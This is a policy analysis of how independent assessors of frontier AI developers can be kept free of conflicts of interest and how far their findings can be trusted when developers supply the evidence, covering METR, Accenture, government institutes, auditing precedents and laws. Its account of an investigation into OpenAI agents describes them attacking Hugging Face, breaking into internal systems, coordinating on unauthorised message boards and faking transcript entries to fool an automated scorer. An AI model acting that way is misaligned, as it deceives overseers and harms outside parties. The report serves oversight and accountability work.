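AEF-1 prohibits control by the developer but requires only disclosure of many other ties. Bak-Coleman notes that the standard does not expressly forbid control by a competitor, which might profit from a harsh report. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now has a project inside OpenAI. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still has the shares or any influence over Goodfire. If Anthropic kept the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose this but would not rule out the project.

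The question about simultaneous jobs is also narrow. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three cases that the question missed:

- During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job.
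- A contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI.
- A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had earlier done consulting work for OpenAI.

The first case is less damaging to the standard than it looks. METR disclosed the job talks even though the checklist question did not require it, and Bak-Coleman learned of them from those disclosures. The standard's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers such talks. In the second case, though, the recent job did not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. A question about the previous few years would have required its disclosure, whether or not anyone judged it relevant.

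An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if they have no conflicts of interest over money or jobs. A checklist can do little about this. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, admitted that worry about whether companies would invite outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. Transluce used it to evaluate how models handle mental health, METR used it for the *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio used it in its working principles. All three are assessors, which have much less power than developers to set the terms of an engagement.

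The letter goes further than the clauses Bak-Coleman quotes. It asks that no frontier AI company own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or reward it for particular findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control, and the developer should have limited time to request redactions on narrow grounds. The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding after an unflattering report. More than 100 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and the political scientist Rob Reich. Several other signatories lead or work for organisations that would compete with consulting firms for this work, so they have an interest in the rule against other business.

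### METR's donors, free model use and personal ties

METR's income is unusually independent of the companies it assesses. METR says it runs on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as well as foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute has also given money, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

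METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Donors often pay commitments over several years, so this figure is not the same as six months' income. It is still a large sum for a non-profit in this field, and it makes METR much less likely to need any developer's money.

METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which it calls significant. OpenAI gave it $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation, only about 0.6% of what METR had just raised. METR could probably pay for that use itself if the models were on sale. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model or a desk in Anthropic's offices, so a developer has more influence over METR through access than through free use.

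Personal ties are harder to measure. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges concludes that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under such rules. That may be too strong, since an organisation can often keep a few conflicted people off a project. But readers cannot judge whether that would be enough in METR's case without knowing which staff have close ties and what work they did.

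Trying to cut off the informal contact that assessors learn from can also do harm. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. Formal interviews that the developer cannot monitor would give assessors the same information with less reliance on friendships.

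METR's donors have attracted criticism too. The Straits Times reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A widely read post by the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose charitable holdings include a stake in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim without checking it. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in late 2025, and Moskovitz said that a foundation held all the shares and that he did not personally benefit from them.

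The evidence for the alleged link is weak. Neither Moskovitz nor the two philanthropic organisations in Bass's account appear on METR's published list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without their original donors. METR's rule against donations also covers employees of frontier companies but not their shareholders. METR could answer much of this criticism by publishing its largest donors' known stakes in AI companies, a disclosure that Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 does not require.

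METR's published work is the best evidence that these ties have not silenced it. METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and later said that the company's public text understated how fast its research was accelerating. These findings do not show that an assessor without such ties would have written the same reports. A better test would be to have a second assessor, with different funders, review the same evidence. In its letter, the forum asks developers to let evaluators report where they disagree with one another.

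### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture, by contrast, is a large commercial firm with no obvious ties to the small field of AI safety non-profits, but it does extensive business with Anthropic, the company it will assess. In December 2025, nine months before the embedded evaluation deal, the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). They also agreed to co-invest in a centre inside Accenture that designs products based on Claude.

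Anthropic is now also paying Accenture directly for the evaluation work, although it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The arrangement fails the forum's condition about other significant business. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria for embedded evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists among these criteria having no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it.

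Accenture's size partly protects its independence. If all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years went to Accenture, the firm would receive about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. Losing that income would hardly threaten the firm. But Faculty, which leads the work, is a much smaller business within Accenture and could depend heavily on the contract.

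Accenture's sales business creates a separate problem, because a damaging report about Claude could hurt services that Accenture sells to its own clients. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). Working with both rivals gives Accenture less reason to favour one over the other, but it still has reason to reassure businesses about AI in general.

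Accenture's experience of how companies use AI is useful, and Anthropic argues that it will inform the evaluations, as quoted by ITPro. Accenture could protect that benefit by separating the evaluators from the sales staff, not tying bonuses to sales of Claude, and publishing how much it earns from Anthropic's products. Even then, both groups would have the same senior managers. The evaluators may see a great deal inside Anthropic, which gives the public more reason to want those managers to have nothing to lose from a bad result.

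### Government institutes

Government institutes do not need fees from developers, and developers cannot buy shares in them. The pressure on them is political, since the ministers who set their budgets may also want AI companies to invest in the country or businesses to adopt AI faster. In 2025, Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes.

Their international network has also changed its name, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and refocused on the science of evaluation. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) presents this work as a way to build trust and "support confident adoption". An institute with a mandate to encourage adoption may find some results unwelcome, although better measurement also helps people worried about safety. The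 American institute also belongs to an administration whose president, according to CNBC, praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

Access is another weak point. Anthropic describes its work with the British and American institutes as voluntary, so a company can in principle end it. Governments do, however, have powers that private assessors lack. In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune (2026).

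Such powers make a government's findings hard to ignore, but a developer is likely to share less informally with a tester whose results could lead to a suspension than with one who can only write a report. There is little public evidence about how much any of these pressures change what the institutes find. The UK institute has published alarming results about Astra, which at least shows that it can embarrass a major developer.

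Public and private assessors are not always independent of each other either. The UK institute donates to METR and works with it. If both judged a model safe, their agreement would be somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations.

### Evidence from financial and environmental auditing

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001. Andersen had approved accounts that concealed much of Enron's debt. In 2000, Enron had paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. These fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole could have survived without Enron. But the Houston office and the partner in charge of the account had far more to lose, which is a good reason not to rely on Accenture's size as a safeguard.

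Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law barred auditors of listed companies from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, and it created the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work. It also barred an audit firm from auditing a client for a year if one of the firm's auditors left to take a top financial job there. The client still pays for the audit, but lawmakers evidently thought they could control that conflict of interest by changing who hires the auditor and who checks the work.

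Enron is a single case and cannot show how much the consulting fees contributed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides much stronger evidence from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

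The trial covered 473 plants over two years. A randomly chosen half formed the treatment group, and the rest kept the old system. The researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed several things for the treatment group:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
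- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the limit. These more honest audits also led the plants to pollute less. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' emissions varied), and the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

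Frontier AI developers choose their assessors and often pay them, much as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Reuters reports that experts have raised concerns about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own assessors. If auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee, neither a plant nor a developer could reward a lenient one with more work.

There are also good reasons to expect a different result in AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but nobody can measure as directly whether a model would help to cause a catastrophe. The Gujarat auditors mostly erred by reporting false numbers. An AI assessor under pressure seems more likely to choose a narrow question or soften a sentence, and repeating the tests would not expose either. The regulator could also punish plants that exceeded the limit, which gave their managers a reason to clean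 up once the readings became accurate.

The trial changed several things together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment. If the repeat measurements caused most of it, a pooled fund for AI assessors would achieve less than expected unless someone also checked their reports. Random assignment works well when many firms can do the same job, but only a handful can currently investigate a frontier model's training.

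### Remedies for the payment problem

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and that assessors need a viable business model. Several remedies would change who pays for the assessment, who chooses the assessor, or who checks the result.

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry funding | No single developer could cut an assessor's pay | Developers might still control the pool together |
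| Government funding | Developers would have no say over pay | Budgets would depend on politics |
| Assignment by a third body | A developer could not pick a lenient assessor | The developer would still control access |
| Cooling-off periods | Evaluators could not negotiate a job while judging the employer | Friendships, and jobs taken after the period ends |
| Accreditation | Readers would know that an assessor met basic standards | A qualified assessor may still be lenient |
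| An auditor of auditors | Assessors would risk exposure for poor work | The inspector would need secret evidence too |

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a common AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into. It argues that philanthropy has helped so far but is too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members and provide the first money. That would be a quick way to start, but the Forum is the developers' industry body. If its members also decided which assessors got grants, an assessor that criticised one company might worry about offending all of them.

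A better version would make contributions compulsory for participants and give an independent board control of the grants. Suppose six developers each paid $20 million a year into such a fund. An assessor who published a harsh report about one of them could still apply for grants from the full $120 million the following year. The developer could retaliate only by refusing the assessor access, and the fund could publish any refusal.

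Government funding, which can come from taxes or a levy, removes developers from the decision entirely. It suits tests that need secret knowledge, such as those on biological weapons. It would be risky as the only source, because a new government could cut the budget or change the priorities, and the institutes' new names show that priorities can change within two years.

Changing who pays the assessor does little if the developer still chooses the assessor. A third body could keep a list of qualified assessors and assign one to each developer, perhaps letting the developer reject one name for security reasons. Assignment would also make companies easier to compare, since none would have selected its own assessor. The field is small today, so the body might have to rotate the same three or four organisations, and assignment would initially change less than it did in Gujarat. It would still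 prevent a developer from dropping an assessor after a bad report.

Cooling-off periods restrict evaluators from taking jobs at companies they have assessed. A one-year wait is normal for some senior roles in finance, but AI companies pay far more than non-profits do, and a long ban could make evaluation a much less attractive career. The least disruptive measure is a rule that evaluators must report any job talks with a company they are assessing and leave the project at once. The assessor loses one person for one project, and there is little excuse for delaying the rule.

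Under accreditation, an outside body would check an assessor's skill, conflicts of interest and security before the assessor gets sensitive work. The European AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence such evaluators should have, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The main danger of accreditation is that established assessors could write the rules to suit themselves. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

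A body that audits the assessors would be the closest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and the proposal for AI Assurance Levels includes one. Each year it could pick a few assessments at random, read the unredacted evidence and judge whether the published conclusions were fair. It could also notice when assessors had asked too narrow a question or softened their wording, which repeating a test would miss. Its inspectors would need enough expertise to disagree with the assessors, and developers would have to trust one more group with their secrets. Even so, it would probably improve findings more than only changing who pays the assessors, because it would give them a reason to fear being too lenient.

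### Finding experts without ties

A common objection is that strict rules would leave nobody to do the work. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. People who understand how large models are trained have often worked at one of those companies or have friends there. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, formerly OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, who now runs Guidelight, a member of the forum.

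Deloitte and PwC, two of the Big Four accounting firms, have much the same conflict of interest as Accenture. Both belong to the Claude Partner Network, through which Anthropic supports firms that help customers use its models. A developer that wanted an experienced auditor with no business ties to Anthropic would have to rule out two of the four obvious candidates.

The shortage of experts is a strong objection to a rule that bars everyone who has ever worked for a developer, because an assessor without such people might miss an important log or accept a poor explanation of how a model was trained. It is a much weaker objection to rules about present interests. A former engineer can sell their shares and stay out of assessments of their old employer for a few years. An organisation can decline consulting work, and a shortage of experts does not justify letting the firm that evaluates Claude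 also sell services based on it.

Medicine has a useful compromise for fields where most experts have commercial ties. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let panel members with such ties join the discussion but not vote on recommendations the ties affect. An AI assessor could similarly let someone who recently worked at Anthropic explain the company's training system to colleagues, while others decide what to investigate and write the conclusion. The report would state the tie and what that person did.

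Steady funding for independent work should also ease the shortage. METR could hire many people with its $71 million, and the Fortune commentary expects a bill called the FRONTIER Act to create a market for outside verification that would attract engineers and auditors. Training them will take time. In the meantime, developers could combine assessors with different weaknesses, such as a non-profit with personal ties and a commercial firm with none, and let each publish its own conclusion.

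## How far can findings be trusted when the developer supplies the evidence?

An assessor with no financial ties to a developer still has to ask the developer for almost everything it examines. METR took no payment for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff retrieved the transcripts and OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could study. The report by Wijk and colleagues describes in detail how the investigators got their evidence. OpenAI mostly cooperated, so the report is a good guide to the errors that can occur even when a developer doesn't appear to be trying to mislead anyone.

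### What only the developer can provide

If assessors are given the wrong version of a model, their findings may be accurate for that version but not for the one people use. If they have no access to the model at all, they can see what it did but will struggle to find out why. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the internal model that OpenAI later deactivated, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore had to infer from transcripts why the agents attacked. They could not, for example, change one line of the instructions and see whether new agents still attacked.

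Logs can be incomplete or wrong even if the developer is honest. Most of the transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agent's isolated environment had reset and erased recent history. The agents had also developed ways to fake entries in their own transcripts so that an automated scorer would judge that they had solved their hacking tasks in the intended way. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST", the output of a hidden command. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler fakes. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, but this did not cover changes the agents had made.

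If assessors see only some of the records, their findings depend on how those records were chosen. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and then roughly 200 more. Its staff had chosen them by searching for signs of a break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. That is a sensible way to find an attack, but it is poorly suited to finding every agent that contributed. The investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and could not find most of the senders of attack-related messages in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found that the transcripts it had selected held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

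OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It chose them with a simple search for the message board the agents had used to communicate. During this third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had successfully faked parts of their transcripts, which became one of the report's main findings. More time and better searches also helped, but an investigation that ended after the second visit would have missed the faking.

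The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. So the investigators could describe the attack accurately without establishing how long the underlying problem had existed or how far it eventually went.

The developer also decides which employees an assessor can question. An assessor who speaks only to the people who built a monitoring system may accept their explanation of a strange gap in its records, because nobody with a different view is available.

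An assessor with good access may still need the developer to invite it back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC (2026) an auditor's worry about publishing an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Readers cannot tell which findings an assessor has softened for this reason. Buck Shlegeris says that Redwood Research is mostly free of this pressure, because losing its official relationships with developers would be unfortunate but would not threaten its existence. Such a loss would do much more harm to an assessor that works mainly inside companies.

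Some protections for trade secrets could make evaluators even more dependent on developers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks to rivals less likely, but it would also leave each evaluator relying on one developer's goodwill, with fewer chances to notice that another company keeps better records.

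### A clean sample from incomplete records

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a company's AI agents break their restrictions. The auditor reads 300 sessions drawn at random from the company's log and finds no violations. If a fraction *p* of the sessions in the log contain a violation, the chance of drawing 300 clean sessions is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.0099, so the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the sessions in the log contain a violation.

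But the log may cover only 60% of the company's agent sessions, perhaps because some teams run agents through a tool that does not record them. The sample provides no information about the other 40%, all of which could be faulty. The overall fault rate could be as high as 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 100%, or about 41%.

Few people would expect every unrecorded session to be faulty. If 5% of them were, the overall fault rate would be at most about 2.6%, but the auditor would need evidence from outside the log to justify assuming 5%. The table therefore keeps the worst-case assumption that every unrecorded session is faulty, and gives the highest overall fault rate consistent with a clean sample.

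| Share of use in the log | After 300 clean sessions | After 3,000 clean sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

When the log covers only 60% of use, reading ten times as many logged sessions hardly helps. The auditor would do much better to look for the missing sessions.

The calculation assumes that the log is accurate, that the auditor draws sessions independently and with equal probability, and that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor notices only half of the faults, the limit for the log rises from about 1% to about 2%. This could happen in practice, as the Hugging Face investigators relied on AI to search the transcripts and later found several cases of tampering that it had missed. The calculation also assumes that the 60% figure, which would usually come from the developer, is correct.

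Coverage depends on how a company selects the sessions it keeps, not just on how many it keeps. If a company saves a random tenth of all sessions, each one has a chance of being selected, so an auditor can draw conclusions about all of them. If it saves the same number from a single product, the auditor learns only about that product.

The Hugging Face investigators tested how complete their final set of transcripts was. They took 100 random messages from the agents' board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found a likely sender for 99, so they could be 95% confident that agents missing from the set had written less than about 5% of the messages.

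This worked because the message board was a second record to check the first against. But the board could not reveal agents that had never posted there, and OpenAI supplied the copy of it too. OpenAI made that copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access, which would have made it fairly easy to delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out.

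### Published facts and private facts

Shlegeris's distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence helps explain where such errors enter an assessment. An assessor who tests a model generates facts, but depends on the developer to provide the right model and enough time. Reviewing a risk report means analysing facts that mostly came from the developer, so the assessor depends on those facts being true and complete. An analyst could reason correctly from the 300 clean sessions and still be wrong about the company, because the mistake was made before the analysis began.

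Shlegeris also distinguishes conclusions by whether readers can see the facts behind them. An assessor may use a company's private information to answer a question and then publish only the answer. He calls this "evidence-laundering", a provisional name that he does not mean as a criticism. Suppose an assessor reports that a monitor missed 12 of 50 simulated attacks. Readers have to trust the assessor's count, but they can decide for themselves whether 12 is too many. If the assessor reports only that, based on private evidence, the monitoring seems adequate, readers have to trust the assessor's judgement as well.

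The two distinctions are separate, as these examples from Shlegeris's classification show.

| | Conclusion rests on facts in the report | Conclusion rests partly on the company's private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Generating facts | Apollo's tests for scheming | Attempts to break into a company's network |
| Analysing evidence | The outside review of DeepMind's safety case | METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report |

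Assessors also withhold information, often keeping the questions in their tests for dangerous abilities private so that developers cannot train models on them. Readers then have to trust that the questions were good, even if the developer has hidden nothing.

Publishing the facts lets outsiders check the reasoning, but it doesn't correct a false number, and additional reviewers may not catch it either. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and that METR and Redwood's assessment informed its own analysis. Groups working from the same records can correct each other's reasoning, but a gap in the records may mislead all of them.

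Publication is not always possible, because a developer's most valuable secrets can also be the facts that matter most for judging risk. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

Assessors also differ in how freely they can publish. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was seeking only its usual redactions, not approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's policy gives it time to build trust with a new firm, but a new firm also has the least reputation to reassure readers who wonder what the company removed.

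### Whether to mark a developer down for withholding

When a developer refuses to share evidence, an assessor can give its best guess or assume the worst. Shlegeris points out a problem with each option. If the assessor gives its best guess, a company with surprisingly bad practices benefits from hiding them. If the assessor gives a low score to any company that withholds evidence, companies have a reason to share, but the score is no longer a good estimate of how risky they are.

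Suppose five developers have security that deserves scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the assessor gives a 5 to any developer that discloses nothing, the two worst gain by withholding their evidence. If it gives a 0 instead, all five gain by disclosing. But the developer that deserves a 9 may still refuse because it thinks the details would help attackers. It would then get a 0, and customers who rely on the rating would avoid the developer with the best security.

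A misleadingly low score can also damage the assessor. Shlegeris notes that the company can dismiss the assessor as ignorant, and that this probably best persuades its own employees and others who have seen private information. These may be the people the assessor most needs to convince. Shlegeris still thinks assessors might be able to win support for ratings that assume the worst, and that they should plausibly try.

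The dilemma is less severe if the assessor considers which companies are likely to stay silent. In the example, the two companies that gain from silence deserve an average of 2, so the guess of 5 was too high. If the assessor guesses 2 instead, the company that deserves a 3 does better by disclosing, and only the worst one stays silent. A realistic guess therefore also gives companies a reason to share evidence. This works less well if good companies often withhold evidence for legitimate reasons, because silence is then only weak evidence of a problem.

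Assessors could also publish two scores, one for their best estimate of a company's safety and one for the level of safety that the evidence establishes. An AI Assurance Level is similarly separate from an audit's conclusion. A company might get a 6 on the first score and a 2 on the second. Someone estimating the risk from the whole industry would use the 6, while someone deciding whether to allow a dangerous model's release would have good reason to use the 2. The company could raise the second score by providing more evidence.

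### The dismissals at OpenAI

Conversations with employees can reveal problems that the supplied records do not. A log contains only what the company's systems were set up to record, but an engineer may know that one team's agents were never connected to the logging system. The Hugging Face investigators used some of their interviews to ask how OpenAI had assembled its datasets. Several OpenAI researchers also told them that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. The transcripts the investigators received could not have shown this, since virtually all dated from July.

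OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response to the attack. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

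Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

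OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three safety researchers it fired had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their public letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to bringing in outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

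The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said exactly what the three researchers did, and outsiders can compare its statement mostly with the researchers' own posts. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons to say little. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to explain internal systems to outsiders could easily break a confidentiality rule, particularly an unclear one.

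Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November, although for a narrower project than METR had proposed.

The dismissals could make assessments less reliable, whoever is right about them. Employees who do not know which conversations might get them fired have a reason to say less. Balesni said publicly that former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC. An assessor cannot easily tell an employee who knows of no problem from one who is afraid to mention it. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and it could easily show this by publishing such rules.

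### Safeguards against selective disclosure

The simplest safeguard is to let assessors draw their own samples. The developer would give the assessor a numbered list of all agent sessions, and the assessor would then pick numbers at random. The developer could not choose flattering sessions, and a refusal to provide a selected session would be obvious. The assessor would still have to trust that the list was complete and that nobody had altered the records.

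Records that the developer does not control can help assessors check the evidence it supplies. Hugging Face said it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts from OpenAI were consistent with that date. Customers and cloud providers may hold similar records of what a developer's agents did, though they will know little about work that stayed inside the company.

Compute accounting could reveal sessions missing from a company's log, even if no outsider witnessed them. Suppose a company's agents used 10 million chip-hours in a month, but the logged sessions account for only 6 million. The auditor would know to ask about the other 4 million before drawing a sample. Brundage and colleagues note that such a gap could mean the company is misleading its auditors or does not fully understand its own activities. The method can still miss short sessions, and auditors must trust whatever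 measures chip use.

An assessor can check whether the tested model is the released one by comparing how often each gives particular answers. It might ask both versions the same odd question 1,000 times. If the test version gives a certain answer 30% of the time and the public version gives it 12% of the time, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. A matching pattern across many questions would be good evidence that the two are the same. But a different system prompt could change the answers of an identical model, and a dishonest developer might recognise the assessor's questions and send them to another version. If a model is used only inside the company, the assessor needs access to the copy that staff use to make the comparison.

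Brundage and colleagues would allow assessors to draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without justification, which makes refusing less rewarding. The assessor and developer could agree on the rule before work starts, for example that the assessor will treat a control as absent if the developer provides no evidence of it within two weeks. The assessor would then not have to decide during a dispute whether to offend a company it hopes to work with again. But the rule doesn't help when the developer has evidence that the assessor doesn't know about.

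Stating the limits of the evidence can also prompt a developer to supply more. In early August, the Hugging Face investigators asked OpenAI for broader data, but offered to publish without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose publication without the data because collecting it would take substantial time. In their next draft, the investigators explained that the transcripts probably contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI then collected a fuller set and invited them back. A less cooperative company might not have done so, but readers would still have known to be cautious. However, assessors can state only the limits they know about, and some readers will remember the conclusion and forget the limits.

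Protected reporting is more useful when the assessor does not know what evidence is missing. Brundage and colleagues conclude from aviation that effective safety reporting needs structural independence and protection from retaliation. Employees at an AI developer could have a confidential way to contact the assessor, written rules about what they may share, and protection from dismissal if they report in good faith. The assessor would still have to confirm what they said. Even with confidentiality, a published finding could expose its source if, for example, only three people knew that somebody had switched off a monitor.

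These safeguards are stronger together. To hide a large internal project, a dishonest developer would have to keep its sessions off the list, account for the chips the project used, and rely on every engineer who knew about it to stay silent. A filter that one person switched off for an afternoon would be much easier to hide.

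## What do laws and public pledges require of outside assessment?

As long as assessment is voluntary, a developer can refuse any safeguard an assessor proposes, such as letting the assessor choose its own sample of records or talk to staff in confidence. A law could remove that choice, but in early December 2026, no American law in force required frontier developers to submit a model to outside testing before release. No AI law or pledge in Europe or the United States let an outside assessor block a release.

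The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, contains the clearest commitment to testing before release. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require an outside audit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose how they use third parties. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go much further than any of the state laws.

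| Instrument | Who must be assessed | By whom | When | How deeply | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (July 2025, voluntary) | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluators, whom the developer appoints | Before release | Tests of the model with "adequate" access | The developer must judge the risk acceptable before it proceeds |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026, audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Every year, regardless of releases | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Publication with redactions, and a possible fine |
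| California SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | The developer decides | Disclosure by the time of release | The developer decides | No set consequence |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | Nobody | Designated or registered auditors | No rule | SB 813 lets verifiers propose their methods | No set consequence for the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Every year | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Publication with redactions, and a possible fine |
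| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | A licensed verifier | Continuously, with reports at least every six months | Whether safety measures are adequate, including for internal use | Recommended fixes; the government may suspend a model |
| White House accord (September 2026, voluntary) | Six companies | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses | No link to releases | Not defined | No set consequence |
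| Developers' safety frameworks | The developer's own models | Third parties the developer chooses | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides |
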